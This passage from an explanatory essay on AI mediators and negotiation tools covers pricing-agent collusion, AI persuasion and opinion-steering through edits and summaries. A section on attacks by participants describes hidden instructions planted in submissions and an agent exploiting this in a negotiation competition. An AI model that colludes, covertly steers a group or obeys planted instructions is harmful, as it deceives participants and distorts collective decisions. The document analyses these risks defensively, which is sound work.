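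Defenders may also need longer than attackers to use the same information. A program that finds a loophole in a housing cooperative's charter could alert every member the same day. But the members need a meeting and a vote to close it, while the people who want to exploit it may only need to show up. Forethought says it isn't confident about which tools are best and asks for more analysis. One reader of its newsletter asked, "Who controls the coordination layer?" Openness alone doesn't resolve this concern. A company that ran the main negotiation service could influence which deals people saw.

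### Who may see what, and who may join

Transparency intended as a safeguard can help a cartel. If the ferry companies must publish every fare immediately, each will notice at once when the other undercuts it. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were much closer to the competitive level when one seller had less data about its rival. A regulator should therefore prefer records that it can inspect but competitors can't.

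The records may not reveal much, either. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans that GPT-4 agents wrote for Fish and colleagues, only 239 mentioned a price war. An investigator looking for a secret agreement would have found none, because the agents never made one. Running a company's whole pricing system against simulated rivals to see what prices it reaches would be more useful.

Competition law has mostly dealt with agreements between people, so it fits the RealPage case better than the simulations. Rico (2025), in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*, reported a settlement between RealPage and federal prosecutors. According to ProPublica, the company agreed to stop surveying landlords for private information and to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor will check that it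 complies. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May 2026, although its summary called the approval preliminary.

Under the settlement, the software may use only a landlord's own data and public information to recommend a rent, according to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The simulations partly support this objection, because the agents in them colluded by watching prices that any real competitor could look up. Limits on private data would not prevent that kind of collusion.

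Authorities can still hold companies responsible for what their software does. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Companies could begin by telling their agents not to collude, since Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affect behaviour. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts safeguards against human collusion to AI agents.

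The remaining option is to set rules for who may use these tools. A registry that helps people find partners could admit tenants freely but require competing landlords to notify a regulator before they form a group. This might work for markets, where the law already defines who competes with whom, but it is much riskier in politics. A government that decides who may use such a registry could exclude the opposition, and Forethought notes that tyrants have always tried to limit people's power to network.

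## Would people trust these tools, and could the tools be manipulated?

Even a safe and fair tool achieves little if people won't use it, and many would rather have a human in charge. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three tasks, chosen at random, were attributed to AI and the other three to human facilitators. After each description, participants said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

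Attributing a task to AI slightly lowered respondents' interest, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and the quality they expected, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). Respondents were especially wary of letting AI summarise opinions and organise arguments, the tasks where researchers expect it to help most. They rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones.

People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no such reluctance. On average, the loss of interest shrank by 0.13 for each point lower that a person rated AI's risks, so it would disappear for someone whose rating was about 2.3 points below the average. These differences could distort who takes part. Suppose a town invites 1,000 residents to an AI-run assembly, and half of them are wary of AI. If 6 per cent of the wary residents accept and 10 per cent of the others do, the wary half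 gets only 30 of the 80 seats. Quotas for age and education might not correct this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that attitudes to AI divide people differently than age and education do.

### What an AI label can cost

People who send an AI to bargain for them may also get worse deals. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, every player was human, but some were labelled as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI averaged £0.73 a round, compared with £0.88 for those labelled as human. They were left out of slightly more deals, but about 71 per cent of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

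The difference began with the first offer and did not clearly change over ten rounds. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the supposed human an average of 3.3 of the 12 points and the supposed AI 2.4. Players did not know their own labels, and those labelled as AI also offered more to supposed humans.

In some groups, the researchers described the AI players as delegates acting for people. This reduced the gap only slightly, to £0.15 a round from £0.16 when they described the AI as acting for itself, although the experiment could not rule out a small benefit. If Mei's delegate faced the same penalty, it would have to bargain about 21 per cent better than she does to match her result. Her negotiation with Tom is very different from an online game in which players can't talk, so the real penalty could be larger or smaller.

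An AI label doesn't always matter. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no significant difference in how people rated trust and fairness in their group when one teammate was labeled as an AI. Players received only anonymous feedback about the whole group, so they couldn't easily single out the AI. In the bargaining game, by contrast, players had to decide how much to offer each opponent.

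### Why do some people prefer AI?

Participants in the Habermas Machine trials preferred its statements to those of amateur human mediators. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Part of the difference from the German survey may be that these participants were judging a process they had just been through, while the survey's respondents were imagining one. Sharoff also points out that the survey did not test any actual AI output. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch agree that experience might make people more supportive, but people have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience.

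Whether people know they are dealing with AI may also matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with either an AI or a human without being told which. In one experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than professional fundraisers.

Experience does not help if people recognise the AI's messages and discount them. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI relayed the junior's views, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors felt ignored. Groups were happier when the AI posted its own counterarguments. Neither method gave the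 juniors much power, and about 80 per cent of decisions still matched what the seniors wanted.

These studies differ in both what people knew and when they gave their opinion, so they can't show which matters more. A better test would be to give everyone the same mediator, tell only half of them that it is an AI, and question both halves before and after the mediation. Organisers of a real consultation can't honestly hide the AI, so they should give more weight to results from people who knew about it.

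People also have to accept decisions that go against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of an issue and displays those experiences beside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, everyone saw decisions they disagreed with, but those who explored the display considered the process more legitimate. Such a display could help a town accept a close vote, but it could also help officials make an unfair decision look acceptable, since it raised trust without changing any outcome.

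### Distrust is weak protection

People can distrust an AI and still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a test with 2,610 people and an AI that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Warnings about this tendency slightly lowered people's trust in the AI but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. Disclosing only that it was an AI had no detectable effect even on trust. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about written policy arguments.

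The influence can be large. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
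|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional fundraiser.

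The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 with the limits on speed and length. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

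Among people the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an effect that fades could still matter if people voted or signed an agreement straight after the conversation.

Because the researchers had instructed these AIs to argue for one side, the results show what a dishonest operator might achieve by giving a mediator a secret goal. They don't show that a mediator told to be neutral would have the same power. The risk of manipulation is probably greater for tools that interview people at length than for the Habermas Machine, which shows them short statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching adds to this risk because it builds rapport. Limiting message length might help, but an AI with such a limit still matched coached debaters.

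### Steering by drafting, editing and summarising

An AI mediator can steer a group's decision without persuading anyone if it controls the options. Suppose five residents must decide how many of 100 parking spaces to remove, and they want to remove 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 respectively. Each prefers the draft closest to their own number, so a draft for 50 would beat any other in a head-to-head vote. But if the mediator writes drafts only for 60, 75 and 90, then 60 wins, even though everyone votes honestly and the software counts the votes correctly. The resident who wants 50 could prevent this if she were allowed to add her own draft.

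Tessler, Evans and colleagues say the Habermas Machine's only safeguard for keeping its drafts diverse was to avoid exact duplicates. They want the drafts to reflect the range of opinions in the group.

An AI that only tidies up people's writing can change the opinions they seem to hold. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to edit or draft posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. All of them shifted the opinions in a consistent direction on at least some topics. One Google model made posts about feminism more favourable and posts about atheism less so. The models' answers to direct questions about atheism were positive, so a test that only asked for a model's opinions would have missed this bias.

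Tsirtsis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how small edits could add up. Suppose everyone in a network starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). An AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1, so a writer at 0.5 appears to be at 0.55. Everyone then repeatedly updates their opinion, giving 20 per cent of the weight to their original view and 80 per cent to what others appear to think. The average opinion x settles where

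x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1)

which gives x ≈ 0.64. A nudge of 0.05 has become a shift of 0.14. The researchers simulated this process on data from real social networks, but did not observe it in real people. It is still a reason for caution about Sharoff's suggestion that AI could turn personal stories into the formal arguments that institutions expect. This could help people whom officials would otherwise ignore, but they should approve the final wording.

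Summaries can leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from Americans about ten public questions, and found that summaries tended to under-represent minority views. Another model, trained on people's ratings, scored the summaries. Its scores matched people's ratings better than those of general-purpose models did, but the correlation was still only moderate (about 0.48).

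*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested how five models summarised European Parliament debates. The summaries tended to omit people who spoke in the middle of a debate, represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and covered left-of-centre parties better. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Summarising each speech separately before combining the results reduced the bias from speaking order, but differences between parties and languages remained.

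There is much less evidence about bias in mediators themselves. The developers' own check of the Habermas Machine was reassuring but limited. Participants reported that they rarely felt pressured, but this is weak evidence because people may not notice what is influencing them. Many mediators persuade, edit and summarise, so the same biases could well appear in mediation, but their size there is unknown.

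### Attacks by participants

Participants, too, can try to manipulate a tool by misstating what they want or submitting false claims. An AI may repeat those claims in a neutral tone that makes them sound established. Organisers can require sources for important claims and let other participants challenge them before anyone votes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest a side discussion modelled on Community Notes, in which AI helps people find sources.

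A participant could also hide an instruction to the AI in a submission, such as an order to present one view as the consensus. One agent exploited the same weakness in the MIT negotiation competition. Hidden instructions are especially dangerous in a large consultation because few people read the original submissions. Software can remove invisible text and process each submission separately, which makes a hidden instruction less likely to affect how the AI treats other submissions. Neither defence is complete, because an instruction could survive into the summaries that the AI later combines.

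Fake participants are a particular problem for bridging because people can raise a statement's score by posing convincingly as the other side. In the earlier Polis example, statement X scored 0.10 and lost to statement Y, which scored 0.36, because only 10 of the 100 people in group B supported X. X's supporters could create 50 fake accounts that support X but otherwise vote like group B. If the software puts those accounts in group B, X's score rises to about 0.38 and it overtakes Y.

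Identity checks make manipulation harder, but they can exclude people without documents and frighten those who need anonymity, such as Yemenis criticising an armed group. Organisers could instead invite people by lottery, as many citizens' assemblies do, so that an attacker can't simply sign up. Publishing the votes without names also helps, because outsiders can then recalculate the scores and look for suspicious patterns, although people with unusual opinions may still be identifiable.

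Another defence is to have several models do the same job and to investigate when they disagree. Suppose a hidden instruction fools each of three models 10 per cent of the time. It would fool two or more of them about 3 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they all share the same weakness. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies had largely similar biases, perhaps because they had learned from much the same internet data. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and people should still check a sample of the original submissions.

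Tessler, Evans and colleagues say it is hard to predict how strategic behaviour would affect a system as complex as the Habermas Machine. Some people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use without understanding how it works. The researchers recommend red teaming, in which testers try to break a system before the public uses it.

### Who answers for the result?

Whoever writes a tool's instructions can shape its results. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the AI model Grok to add context to posts. Grok was more likely to add supportive context to posts opposing abortion than to posts supporting abortion rights. The researchers traced this to a single guideline in the platform's instructions, which they could do because X had published how the feature worked. A city that buys an AI mediator should insist on the same openness. Tsirtsis and colleagues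 think existing EU law may not be enough to address this kind of influence.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that a company supplying AI models could decide which positions they will argue for. Giving both sides of a dispute the same model wouldn't solve this if the model argues better for one side. A public body could reduce its dependence on any one supplier by keeping the right to switch and by testing the replacement model on old cases.

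Someone also has to choose the tool's goal, which is a political choice even when it looks technical. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe a dispute over how to allocate kidneys for transplant in the United States. The rules took account of time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient stood to gain, but critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. After a 20-year process that included public consultations, officials adopted a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised. An AI mediator's goal needs similar scrutiny, because a tool designed to maximize average approval may choose a different statement from one designed to protect the least satisfied person.

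The wording of the question can matter more than the model or its goal. If a council asks how many parking spaces to remove, residents who want to keep them all are at a disadvantage, because the question presupposes that some will go. Participants should be able to propose changes to the question before the discussion starts, and someone other than the council should decide whether to accept them.

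In the Habermas Machine trials, participants could criticise a draft and vote against it, which was enough because nothing depended on the result. When the result will affect a real decision, a participant also needs a way to appeal. If a summary misrepresents her, she should be able to see which passage the AI based on her contribution and ask a person to correct it. If she suspects fake accounts or a biased model, she needs a reviewer who is independent of both the organisers and the supplier, and who can order a new run or set the result aside. The review also has to happen before the decision is carried out, because it may be hard to reverse afterwards.
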